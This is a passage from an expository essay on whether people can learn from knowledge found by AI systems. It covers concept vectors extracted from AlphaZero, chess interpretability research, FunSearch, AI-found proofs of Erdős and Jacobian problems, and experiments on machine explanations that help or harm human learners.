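The researchers look for the sparsest vector for which the chosen line scores at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. If a concept matters only to the side carrying out the plan, they use every second position. When a plan aims to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the chosen line should get the lower score. This reverses all the inequalities, which only changes the sign of the vector.

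A vector of zeros solves the problem as printed, because it satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible size, but this solution is useless. A working version has to exclude it, for instance by requiring a gap of at least 1 between the two sides of each inequality.

As an invented example of that requirement, suppose that a layer has three activations, and that subtracting the rejected line's activations from the chosen line's gives $(2,1,0)$ at the first step and $(2,-1,1)$ at the second. The smallest vector that meets the requirement is $(\tfrac12,0,0)$, so the first activation alone can account for the choice. Now add a second rejected line with a difference of $(-1,0,2)$. The old vector gives $-\tfrac12$ for this line and fails, and the smallest one that works becomes $(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac34)$. Schut and colleagues compare the chosen line with several rejected ones because each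 comparison rules out some explanations that had fitted by luck.

In the layers that the researchers used, the vector has 16,384 weights. A line of ten moves, with rejected lines starting at six different steps, gives at most 60 inequalities. With so many more weights than inequalities, some vector will nearly always fit, whether or not a concept lies behind the choice. The search also picks the line with the best evaluation, so a vector that simply represents "this position is good for me" could score the chosen line higher at every step. Evidence that a vector represents anything useful therefore has to come from the filters.

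### Teaching a weaker network

The first filter tests whether another network can learn something from the concept and apply it in new positions. The test uses examples that Schut and colleagues call prototypes, which are other positions in which the same vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one at every step.

The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, that can play chess but usually chooses different moves in these positions. To measure how often student and teacher agree, the researchers compute

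$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{test positions where both networks prefer the same move}}{\text{all test positions}}$$

and take the latest saved version with an overlap below 0.2. They divide the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, then adjust the student's weights to reduce

$$\sum_{x}\sum_{m}\pi_{\text{teacher}}(m\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(m\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(m\mid x)}.$$

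The first sum runs over the training positions $x$ and the second over the legal moves $m$, and $\pi(m\mid x)$ is the probability a network gives to move $m$ in position $x$. The total is zero when the student gives every move the same probability as the teacher. The researchers then measure the overlap again on the test set, so memorising the training positions doesn't help.

Copying a much stronger player should help a student whichever positions are used, so as a control, Schut and colleagues also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, labelled with AlphaZero's moves. In the results they plot, students trained on the prototypes learned the concept's test positions faster than the controls. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

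The students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions did. This suggests that prototypes are good teaching material, but it makes the result harder to interpret because part of the benefit was evidently not specific to the concept. Positions selected for a clear difference between good and bad lines might teach a weak player more than random ones, whatever idea they share.

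Schut and colleagues say that 97.6% of the candidates dropped out at this stage. When they describe how they chose the student, they present this figure as a result of the 0.2 limit. It therefore isn't clear how many candidates failed because no student could learn them, and the figure doesn't show that 97.6% of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable.

For the 2.4% that passed, the test shows that another copy of AlphaZero's network can learn from the examples. The student has the same architecture as the teacher and an earlier state of the same weights, so it already represents the board in a similar way, an advantage a person doesn't have. But Schut and colleagues then showed prototypes to four grandmasters, who all matched AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards.

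### Scoring novelty

A concept that passes the first filter may already be well known to chess players. The second filter therefore compares positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from games between grandmasters. The researchers run both collections through AlphaZero's network and put the activations for each collection in a table, with one row for each position.

A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, then finds a set of directions for each table. The first is the direction along which the activations are strongest overall, the second is the strongest at right angles to the first, and so on. If you add up multiples of the first $k$ directions, you can reconstruct some vectors well and others badly. The novelty score is the error with the human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's:

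$$\text{novelty}(v)=\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i h_i\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i a_i\Big\rVert^2$$

Here $h_1,\dots,h_k$ are the directions from human games, $a_1,\dots,a_k$ are those from AlphaZero's games, and $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the coefficients that give the closest fit. (The article takes the directions from the columns of $U$ in the decomposition $Z=U\Sigma V^\top$, but with one row per position, only the columns of $V$ have the same length as a concept vector.) A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions fit the concept better. Schut and colleagues accept a concept only if the score is positive for every $k$ they try.

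Another invented example shows how this works. Let the first two human directions be $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and let AlphaZero's be $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$.

| Invented concept vector | Score with $k=1$ | Score with $k=2$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 2) | 8 − 5 = 3 | 4 − 1 = 3 | accepted |
| (2, 3, 1) | 10 − 5 = 5 | 1 − 4 = −3 | rejected |

With $k=1$, the human direction reproduces only the first entry of $(1,2,2)$, which leaves an error of $2^2+2^2=8$. AlphaZero's direction reproduces only the second entry, which leaves $1^2+2^2=5$. The second concept therefore looks even more novel than the first at $k=1$, but it fails the novelty test because the human directions fit it better than AlphaZero's at $k=2$.

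This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

### More directions in AlphaZero's games

Schut and colleagues also have more general evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack. They took 17,184 positions from each source and measured the rank of each table, meaning the number of independent directions in it. They use rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts.

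| Part of the network | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Largest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19, the last layer of the main body | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23, the policy layer | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have 412 more directions than human games at layer 19 (about 5% more) and 227 more at layer 23, so Schut and colleagues searched for concepts in those two layers. At the input, AlphaZero's games have slightly fewer directions, so they conclude that a greater variety of positions doesn't explain the gap.

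That conclusion is premature, because the input rank doesn't capture some kinds of variety. Suppose the input has two features, and a later layer keeps both and adds their product. One sample contains the positions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. A second sample contains those two and $(1,1)$. Both samples have rank 2 at the input. In the later layer, the first sample becomes $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, which still has rank 2. The second sample also includes $(1,1,1)$, so it has rank 3. The extra direction appears because two familiar features occurred together only in the second sample. AlphaZero's games could easily differ from human games in this way if they begin with different openings or last longer.

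A higher rank also doesn't show how much the two sets of directions overlap. AlphaZero's sample must contain at least 412 directions that are missing from the human one. But 7,857 and 8,269 add up to 16,126, less than the 16,384 directions available, so the ranks are consistent with no overlap at all. The human games could contain thousands of directions that never occur in AlphaZero's. That alone wouldn't prove that grandmasters know thousands of concepts that AlphaZero lacks, and the opposite inference needs the same caution.

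The sample is also small compared with the record of human chess. If every position counts, 17,184 positions is about 215 games of 40 moves each, whereas McGrath and colleagues drew their positions from 100,000 human games. Schut and colleagues chose the number to exceed the size of every layer, so the sample size doesn't limit the rank. More human games might still add directions missing from this sample.

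### What the novelty score can't show

The novelty score has the same weaknesses as the ranks, and it can also be high for something that grandmasters know but rarely play. If the third human direction in the invented example above is $(0,0,1)$, then human games do contain the feature that made $(1,2,2)$ look new, only more weakly than the other two. The scores for $k=1$ and $k=2$ are still 3, so a filter that tried only those values would accept the concept.

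A strong player may know an idea but not use it because it is too hard to calculate at the board or too risky against a human opponent. Books and published analysis also contain many lines that nobody has played in a tournament, and the score does not include them.

AlphaZero's own network also processes both collections, so if grandmasters understand something the network doesn't represent, neither table will contain a direction for it. And since the candidate concepts came from AlphaZero's games, directions from those games may fit them better for reasons unrelated to knowledge. You could estimate the size of this effect by running the same comparison between two groups of grandmasters who prefer different openings. If one group's ideas regularly came out as "novel" against the other's, the score would mostly be measuring style.

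Schut and colleagues use the score because the alternative is subjective. They point out that any complex idea in chess is related to some familiar one, and that any description in words will make it sound familiar. This is a reasonable defence of a numerical measure, but showing that a concept is "new to the literature" would still require a search of earlier work. Chess historians could look for the same manoeuvres in old games and annotations, at least for the concepts that grandmasters saw, because the researchers published all the prototypes from that part of the study.

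### Concepts as directions

The method assumes that a concept is linear, meaning that it can be detected by checking whether a weighted sum of activations exceeds a threshold. This can fail for a concept such as opposite-coloured bishops, where each side has one bishop and the two move on squares of different colours. Suppose one activation in a layer is 1 if White's bishop is on light squares and 0 if it is on dark, and a second activation does the same for Black's bishop. The concept is present when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of the two can detect this, because if each activation is enough on its own to push the sum over the threshold, both together will push it over as well.

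A network can get around this by computing the answer in an earlier layer and storing it as a separate activation. Much of what researchers have found in neural networks seems to be linear, including the human concepts in AlphaZero, but those are the concepts that linear methods could find. Schut and colleagues accept that they may miss others, and this could matter more for unfamiliar concepts than for a familiar one like having both bishops.

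Missing some concepts wouldn't make the ones they found less real. For those, it matters more whether AlphaZero uses the vector when it chooses a move. The vector separates chosen lines from rejected ones, but so would anything that correlates with the real reason for the choice. Researchers could test this by adding the vector to the activations or removing it, then checking whether the network's preferred moves change as expected. Researchers have made similar changes to language models' activations. The LessWrong post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* relates the chess method to representation engineering, in which researchers find vectors in a similar way and use them to control how a model behaves.

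### A vector without a rule

In the first puzzle for one of the published concepts, the natural move is to develop White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero puts it on g5 instead, Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The detour is useful because the pawn move weakens the protection around Black's king. Four moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop (9 points of material for 6 on the usual scale) and goes on developing pieces. White is better in the resulting position, but would be lost if Black's pawn were not on h6.

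The second puzzle for the same concept starts with a quiet queen move. It prepares, among other things, a pawn sacrifice that opens the side of the board where White's own king stands.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but they think AlphaZero combines them in a new way. They describe the concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals. That description would fit many plans, and they admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. The method produces a list of weights and a set of examples, but nothing like Robertie's rule for backgammon openings, which tells a player when to take a risk and why.

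To help interpret the new vectors, the researchers drew a graph linking them to human-labelled concepts, based on how strongly they are related and how often they occur together. The concept in these puzzles is linked to "space" and "recapture". A player can learn from this that the plan tends to gain room and win back material, but many other good plans do too.

The two puzzles may also have nothing in common that a person would recognise. They are grouped together because both satisfy the vector's inequalities, but a vector that mixed two or three separate ideas could satisfy those inequalities too. Schut and colleagues use several rejected lines partly to make such mixtures less likely.

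### Later work on chess networks

AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the extraction on it. Much of the later research uses Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine with a similar design. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines a version of Leela's network that has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it handles each of the 64 squares separately, so researchers can study the activations for a single square.

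Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that Leela's network looks ahead even when the engine's search is off. McGrath and colleagues had earlier seen hints of this in AlphaZero, whose network could partly tell whether the opponent threatened mate on the next move. These findings make it harder to treat a concept vector as a piece of knowledge, because a direction that separates good lines from bad ones could carry the result of a short calculation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that preferences learned in training can override such a calculation when the network chooses a move.

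Some of this research tests whether a component affects the network's moves. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) mentions a study by Litman of Maia-3, a small chess network with 5 million parameters. Litman disabled a single component and found that it had been suppressing aimless knight moves. Outside chess, researchers have traced how networks plan in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, and shown that the parts they identified influence the moves. These results are stronger evidence of causation than a concept vector gives, but the knowledge involved isn't new to people.

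*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) breaks a network's activity into many small features and checks them against explicit rules about the board. It measures how often a feature is active when its rule holds and how often the rule holds when the feature is active. Three chess players also scored features from 1 to 5 for consistency and complexity. An explicit rule is a much clearer way to say what a feature means, but somebody has to be able to write it, so the method works best for ideas that people already have.

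It is also unclear how far a chess network's concepts apply beyond familiar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that Schut and colleagues looked only at standard chess, and runs its own experiments in Chess960, where the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order. The network it studies has a rating of about 2750 in standard chess, level with the world's best players, but plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level. That network was trained on another engine's evaluations and plays without search, so AlphaZero might do better. Testing the extracted concepts in Chess960 would still be useful, because a concept vector that stopped working there would represent a pattern from standard chess rather than a general idea about how to play.

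*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a different way to learn a machine's concepts, in which a language model would give examples, set quizzes and find out what the person had misunderstood. The person would then predict whether the concept applies to new positions. This would work for AlphaZero's concepts as they stand, since the inequalities already determine which positions count as prototypes. It would also be a harder test than finding AlphaZero's move, because a strong player can often find a good move without knowing which concept it is meant to illustrate.

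## Learning from programs and proofs that machines write

Programs and proofs are written in languages that people already use, so they don't need to be interpreted the way a concept vector does. But a reader can check every line of a proof without understanding why it works. It is better evidence of learning if the reader can restate the main idea in a few words, simplify the argument without making it invalid, or use the idea on another problem.

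### FunSearch and the cap set problem

DeepMind's FunSearch, a program search from 2023, is an early example. One of its targets was the cap set problem, the problem of finding how large a cap set can be. A cap set is a collection of lists of $n$ digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position.

People wrote a fixed program that went through the lists in order of priority and added each one to the set unless it completed a forbidden triple. The language model wrote only the function that assigned the priorities. For lists of eight digits, one of its functions led to a cap set with 512 members, 16 more than the previous record.

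Reading the code led to progress on a related problem. Mathematicians can build large cap sets from small ones using a pattern called an admissible set, and FunSearch found one made of 792 lists of 12 digits. The researchers noticed that the code treated the 12 positions as four groups of three, and then found that rotating the digits within any group always gave another member of the set. This symmetry lets a search accept or reject up to $3^4=81$ lists at once. The researchers restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry, which made lists of up to 24 digits manageable. The largest cap sets grow in size roughly like $C^n$, and the new searches raised the proven minimum for $C$ from 2.2180 to 2.2202.

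Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the project, said he learned something from studying FunSearch's solutions. The symmetry is stronger evidence than his statement because other people can check it and see what it made possible. However, the researchers used the symmetry on the same family of problems, and FunSearch still did the searching.

### Erdős problem 1196

In April 2026, Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve Erdős problem 1196. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, the model took about 80 minutes to find the solution and another 30 to write it up.

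The problem is about primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The primes form such a set, and so do the numbers from 51 to 100. Erdős measured a primitive set by adding up $1/(a\log a)$ over its members $a$. In 1966 he and two colleagues conjectured that if every member is at least $x$, the sum is at most 1 plus an error that shrinks to zero as $x$ grows. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University had proved the best earlier bound, about 1.399.

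*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), by Alexeev, Barreto and six colleagues including Price, Lichtman and Tao, sets out the new method. It uses chains such as 1, 3, 6, 12, in which each number divides the next. Such a chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set, so if you generate a chain at random, the probabilities that it contains each member add up to at most 1. To prove the conjecture, you need a random chain that passes through each large $n$ with probability close to $1/(n\log n)$.

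The chain that works is easiest to describe downwards, from a number to its divisors. From $n$, it divides by a divisor $q$ with probability $\Lambda(q)/\log n$, where $\Lambda(q)$ is $\log p$ if $q$ is a power of a prime $p$, and zero otherwise. From 12, for example, it goes to 6 or 3 with probability 0.279 each, and to 4 with probability 0.442. The probabilities add up to 1 because the values of $\Lambda(q)$ for the divisors of $n$ add up to $\log n$.

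One of the paper's proofs runs this chain upwards from 1. It uses a weight $\nu$ with $\nu(1)=1$ and moves from $m$ to $mq$ with probability

$$P(m\to mq)=\frac{\nu(mq)}{\nu(m)}\cdot\frac{\Lambda(q)}{\log(mq)}.$$

If the chain reaches every smaller divisor $m$ of $n$ with probability $\nu(m)$, then it reaches $n$ with probability

$$\sum_{q\mid n,\ q>1}\nu(n/q)\cdot\frac{\nu(n)}{\nu(n/q)}\cdot\frac{\Lambda(q)}{\log n}=\frac{\nu(n)}{\log n}\sum_{q\mid n}\Lambda(q)=\nu(n).$$

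The weight must also make the upward probabilities from each number add up to 1. Tao conjectured that such a weight exists, George Lowther proved it, and Will Sawin and Kevin Barreto independently found a formula. For large $n$, the weight is close to $1/(n\log n)$. It follows that if every member of a primitive set is at least some large $x$, the set's sum exceeds 1 by at most about $1.154/\log x$.

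Much of the earlier work, starting with a 1935 paper by Erdős, can be read in hindsight as using a different chain, which always divides by the largest prime factor. From 12, this chain goes to 4, 2 and 1. The same argument with this chain gives a bound of about 1.781. The argument also applies to a wider class of sets, for which 1.781 is the best possible bound, so it can't lower the bound to 1 without a further idea.

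It is less clear how much of this came from the model. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, cites online commenters who said that earlier attempts began by translating the problem into probability, whereas GPT kept to the original terms. Tao told him that GPT's solution nevertheless made an implicit link to probability. People who read the solution therefore probably contributed to the explicit account in terms of random chains.

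### What readers did with the proof

Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of human taste and convention. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the result "reasonably interesting", though he hadn't thought the same of earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems. Tao said in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* (2026) that "we have discovered a new way to think about large numbers", but that its long-term significance was not yet clear.

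Lichtman also said that it took an expert to sift through the raw output and understand it. He and Tao then shortened the proof. Within weeks, the method had given several other results.

| Result | Status before | What AI did for the first version of the new proof |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1196 | open since 1966 | found it in an autonomous run |
| Problem 1217, on long divisibility chains | open since 1966 | found it in a similar run |
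| Problem 164: no primitive set has a larger sum than the primes | already proved by Lichtman | assisted; people supplied the downward chain and suggested two key lemmas |
| No primitive set of even numbers has a larger sum than the set {2} | open | assisted |
| A revised conjecture of Banks and Martin on sets built from odd primes | open | assisted |

This shows that the method is useful beyond the problem it came from. It is weaker evidence that people learned the method, because models helped with every row. Przemek Chojecki also used GPT-5.4 when he applied similar methods to problem 858.

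Alexeev and colleagues' account of where the method struggles is better evidence of understanding. They explain that the chain can jump from 12 straight to 3, missing all the numbers with exactly two prime factors, which may make it a poor tool for sharpening the error in problem 1196. For the Banks–Martin conjecture, they allow division only by single primes and adjust the probabilities. They also explain why the method doesn't yet help with problem 143, which is about real numbers, where the divisibility order seems to have no counterpart. A reader who knows this can tell when the procedure applies, and so has a concept in the sense used earlier.

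### The unit distance conjecture

Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$ and large enough $n$, at most $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this. Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

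Erdős's own best example was a square grid. In a large grid, almost every point has 16 others at distance $\sqrt{65}$, because $65=1^2+8^2=4^2+7^2$. Shrinking the grid by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$ turns these into unit distances. Using $1{,}105=5\times13\times17$ instead of 65 gives 32 such points. But larger numbers need larger grids, so the count of unit distances grows only slightly faster than the number of points $n$.

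The grid consists of the complex numbers $a+bi$ with whole $a$ and $b$. The model's construction replaces them with numbers from larger systems, called number fields, in which each number has $f$ complex coordinates instead of one. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Choose a system in which any number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them.
2. Find many such numbers by factorising primes. In the ordinary grid, 5 factorises as $(2+i)(2-i)$, and the ratio $(2+i)/(2-i)$ has absolute value 1. In a larger system a single prime can have many pairs of factors like these, and each pair offers a choice.
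3. Collect the points of a lattice in this system whose coordinates all lie within a fixed radius. Adding a number from step 2 moves a point by exactly 1 in every coordinate.
4. Keep one coordinate of each point, which gives a set of points in the plane.

With suitable choices, there are at most $a^f$ points and at least $\tfrac12 b^f$ unit distances, where $b>a$ and neither depends on $f$. If $N=a^f$, then $b^f=N^{\log b/\log a}$, and the exponent is greater than 1 and does not depend on $f$.

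This works only if the lattice doesn't become too sparse as $f$ grows. Golod and Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to build suitable systems, and later number theorists controlled how primes factorise in them. The new step was to use these systems for a question about points in the plane.

Mathematicians restate the idea clearly in the comments. Arul Shankar describes it as a reversal of Erdős's approach, because the new construction keeps the same primes and changes the number system, while Erdős kept one number system and used more and more primes. Timothy Gowers measures a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. His list for this proof begins with looking for a counterexample and generalising Erdős's grid. The next hint, from Will Sawin, is to try number systems of growing degree but keep the primes bounded. More hints might be necessary,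 but Gowers guesses that the whole list would be fairly short.

Sawin also simplified the argument. The model had used several primes, and after reading its proof he saw that one was enough. The simplified proof gives an exponent of only about $1+6\times10^{-38}$. His follow-up paper, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), raised the exponent to 1.014114, a figure Senger quotes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026). The best known upper bound on the exponent is still $4/3$.

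Sawin could also explain why people had missed the construction. Keeping one number system and letting the radius grow, which seems natural, gives Erdős's bound again whichever system you choose. That result gives no reason to try a sequence of systems. Sawin also tried to apply the idea to two related problems, the number of distinct distances and unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles to both.

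Bloom asks whether the proof has taught people anything new about the problem, and answers "a moderated yes". The proof shows that number theory is much more useful for such questions than people suspected. But it adds no new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

A formal version of the proof serves a different purpose. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents one that has 14,831 lines of Lean and takes two earlier theorems as given. Alon and colleagues present the proof in only a few pages for readers who have taken a graduate course in algebraic number theory, and a person would read those pages to learn the method.

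### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, is about maps whose outputs are polynomials in a point's coordinates. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, you can undo the map locally. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original map everywhere.

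On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the model Claude Fable 5:

$$\begin{aligned}
f_1&=(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\
f_2&=y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\
f_3&=2x-3x^2y-x^3z
\end{aligned}$$

A computer algebra program can confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere. You can check the rest by hand. The map sends the points $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2)$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2)$ all to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$, so it has no inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) had an independent machine-checked proof by 20 July, reported in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

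Someone who has done all this knows that the conjecture is false but not how to find another counterexample. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI gave no explanation. They explain the combinations of $x$, $y$ and $z$ in the formulas, but not the coefficients.

Other readers found a method within days. Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July, Tao posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog the next day, and David Speyer gave a geometric explanation on 23 July. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) works through Speyer's idea.

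It starts with a plane curve whose points are $(-3w^2+4w,\ -w^3+w^2)$. Three tangent lines of this curve pass through a typical point $(X,Y)$, and they touch the curve at the values of $w$ that solve

$$w^3-2w^2+Xw-2Y=0.$$

One map takes a tangent line, and a position $\gamma$ along it, to a point in the plane. A typical point comes from three different inputs, so the map has no inverse. Its Jacobian determinant is $2\gamma$, which is zero on the curve, where two of the three inputs merge. Adding a third coordinate and changing variables cancels the factor $\gamma$ and leaves a constant determinant. Inputs that would have merged now go to infinity, which the conjecture's condition allows. The coefficients come from requiring that the new map still consists of polynomials.

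With this explanation, you can produce a collision from any three different numbers that add up to 2. For example, −1, 0 and 3 solve the equation above with $X=-3$ and $Y=0$. For each number $w$, you compute $\gamma=(X+3w^2-4w)/2$, and then $x=1/\gamma$, $y=w-\gamma$ and $z=5\gamma^2-3w\gamma-\gamma^3$.

| $w$ | $\gamma$ | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1/2 | −3 | 18 |
| 0 | −3/2 | −2/3 | 3/2 | 117/8 |
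| 3 | 6 | 1/6 | −3 | −90 |

Alpöge's map sends all three points to $(0,-3,1)$.

Gao extends the construction to every dimension above two. Claude helped with the proofs, but Gao says the main idea was his own. Van den Essen (2026), whose book helped to make the conjecture widely known, has since published *An elementary way to find a counterexample*. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions. The three formulas don't show what method, if any, Claude used to find the original map, so people had to work one out from the example.

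### More results than readers

These three results got quick attention from leading specialists because the problems were well known. Most machine-written mathematics may not get the same attention. Jin and colleagues found 50 mathematics papers from March 2026 whose authors said that AI had helped to construct a proof, and 445 from the first 20 days of August. The number of papers that reported using AI to formalise or verify results rose from 23 to 164. Some of the growth may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose AI use.

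In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. Refereeing them all at the rate of First Proof's second round would take about 555 experts.

The checking can be uneven, as OpenAI's results that month show. Several groups reproved its matrix multiplication bound, but OpenAI had to withdraw three other manuscripts, none of them formalised. Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, told Castelvecchi that AI can produce something that looks convincing but takes a lot of time to check for mistakes.

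### Correct proofs that nobody has read

If a computer has checked a proof and people have confirmed that the formal statement is the right one, mathematicians can rely on the theorem and stop trying to disprove it, even if nobody has read the argument. They already accept some results on a similar basis. Since 1976, the proof that four colours are enough for any map has depended on a computer check of more cases than anyone would go through by hand.

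People can also learn where to look from a proof they haven't read. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof, believes that the same group could have found a counterexample with about as much work as they put into understanding the model's. But nobody had a reason to assemble them or to expect the conjecture to be false. If she is right, a verified answer that the conjecture was false would have been valuable to them even without the argument.

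The case against starts from the view that the goal of mathematics is to understand mathematical phenomena. Jeremy Avigad, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, expressed this view to Castelvecchi, adding that "we don't want AI just outputting stuff and saying 'Yes, the theorem is true'". Similarly, William Thurston thought in 1994 that the unease about the proof of the four-colour theorem came from a desire for a proof that people could understand, and had little to do with doubts that it was correct.

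Machine proofs that nobody reads may also hold back other research. Gowers points out that when Larry Guth and Nets Katz nearly settled the related problem of distinct distances, they brought in unexpected tools that later helped solve many other problems. If a machine had settled that question first with a proof that nobody read, people might have had less reason to develop those tools.

Both sides are right about different kinds of knowledge. A formally checked proof adds a fact that people can use, but it doesn't add a method until someone reads it. Without a formal check, people can't rely on the fact either, as the three withdrawn manuscripts show.

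## Testing whether people have learned the method

Mathematicians can show that they understand a machine's proof by simplifying it or explaining where it fails. Most people who learn from a machine leave no such evidence, so researchers have to test them. A better score after the lesson isn't enough to show that they learned the method, because people also improve through practice, and they can repeat an answer without knowing why it is right.

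### Michie's ultra-strong criterion

In 1988 the British computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three standards for programs that learn from data, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues set out in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018):

- A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data.
- A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols, for example as explicit rules.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches this to a person, who then performs better than someone who studies the same data alone.

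By these standards TD-Gammon was a weak learner, since it output only numbers and people had to work out the rules. The ultra-strong criterion calls for a self-study control, a comparison group that practises on the same material without the machine's teaching. The criterion doesn't require the idea to be new.

Muggleton and colleagues ran the first documented test of the criterion. They thought the main obstacle had been the lack of a way to measure understanding, so they adapted one from school reading tests. People study a short logic program and then answer questions about what follows from it.

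In one example, X stands in relation $p$ to Y if X stands in relation $p_1$ to some Z, and Z stands in relation $p_1$ to Y. Here $p_1$ means "is a parent of" and $p$ means "is a grandparent of", although those words don't appear in the program. If John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, then John stands in relation $p$ to Harry. In the first experiment, people's understanding depended both on how complex a program was and on whether it contained unnamed relations like $p_1$. The concepts extracted from AlphaZero are also unnamed.

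The second experiment used Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples. Participants couldn't work out a certain relation from the examples by themselves, but they could apply Metagol's definition of it correctly. Muggleton and colleagues conclude that people can easily understand some ideas that are hard for them to discover, once someone explains them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning, and argues that AI systems that do science should aim for it.

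### Explanations that made people worse

A correct explanation can also do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measure the effect of an explanation as

$$E=C_{\text{explained}}-C_{\text{self-study}},$$

where each $C$ is a group's average accuracy on new cases. The explanation is beneficial if $E$ is positive and harmful if it is negative.

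Researchers who wanted to teach noughts and crosses disguised it as the "Island Game", because many adults already play the original perfectly. Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three that share a resource. Each winning combination corresponds to a line in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

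A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning that use the idea of a "pair", which is two of your marks in a line whose third square is empty. The rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. Your opponent can't win at once and can block only one of your pairs, so you complete the other. MIPlain states this rule in two clauses. It needs five for a win in three moves, because that rule must also cover what happens after the opponent's reply.

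All participants first learned how to play and what a pair is. They then chose moves in 15 positions, without any teaching. In the training stage, they chose between two moves in each of nine positions and found out which was right. One group also saw explanations in words and pictures based on MIPlain's rules, while the self-study group had to work out the reasons on their own. Both groups then chose moves in 15 more positions, which were rotated and flipped versions of the first 15, and explained six of their choices in writing.

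People who learned from short rules that were easy to carry out did significantly better than the self-study group. People whose rules did not meet these conditions did significantly worse than that group, even though the rules were correct.

Ai and colleagues describe the conditions as a "cognitive window" with two limits. One concerns how many possible rules a learner has to search through to find the right one:

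$$m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of clauses in the rule, $m$ is the number of templates for a clause, $p$ is the number of relations that can fill a template, and $j$ is the largest number of conditions in a clause. With four templates, five relations and at most two conditions per clause, there are $4\times5^3=500$ possible rules with one clause, 250,000 with two and 125 million with three. They predict that the explanation will do harm if the number of possible rules is too large for the learner.

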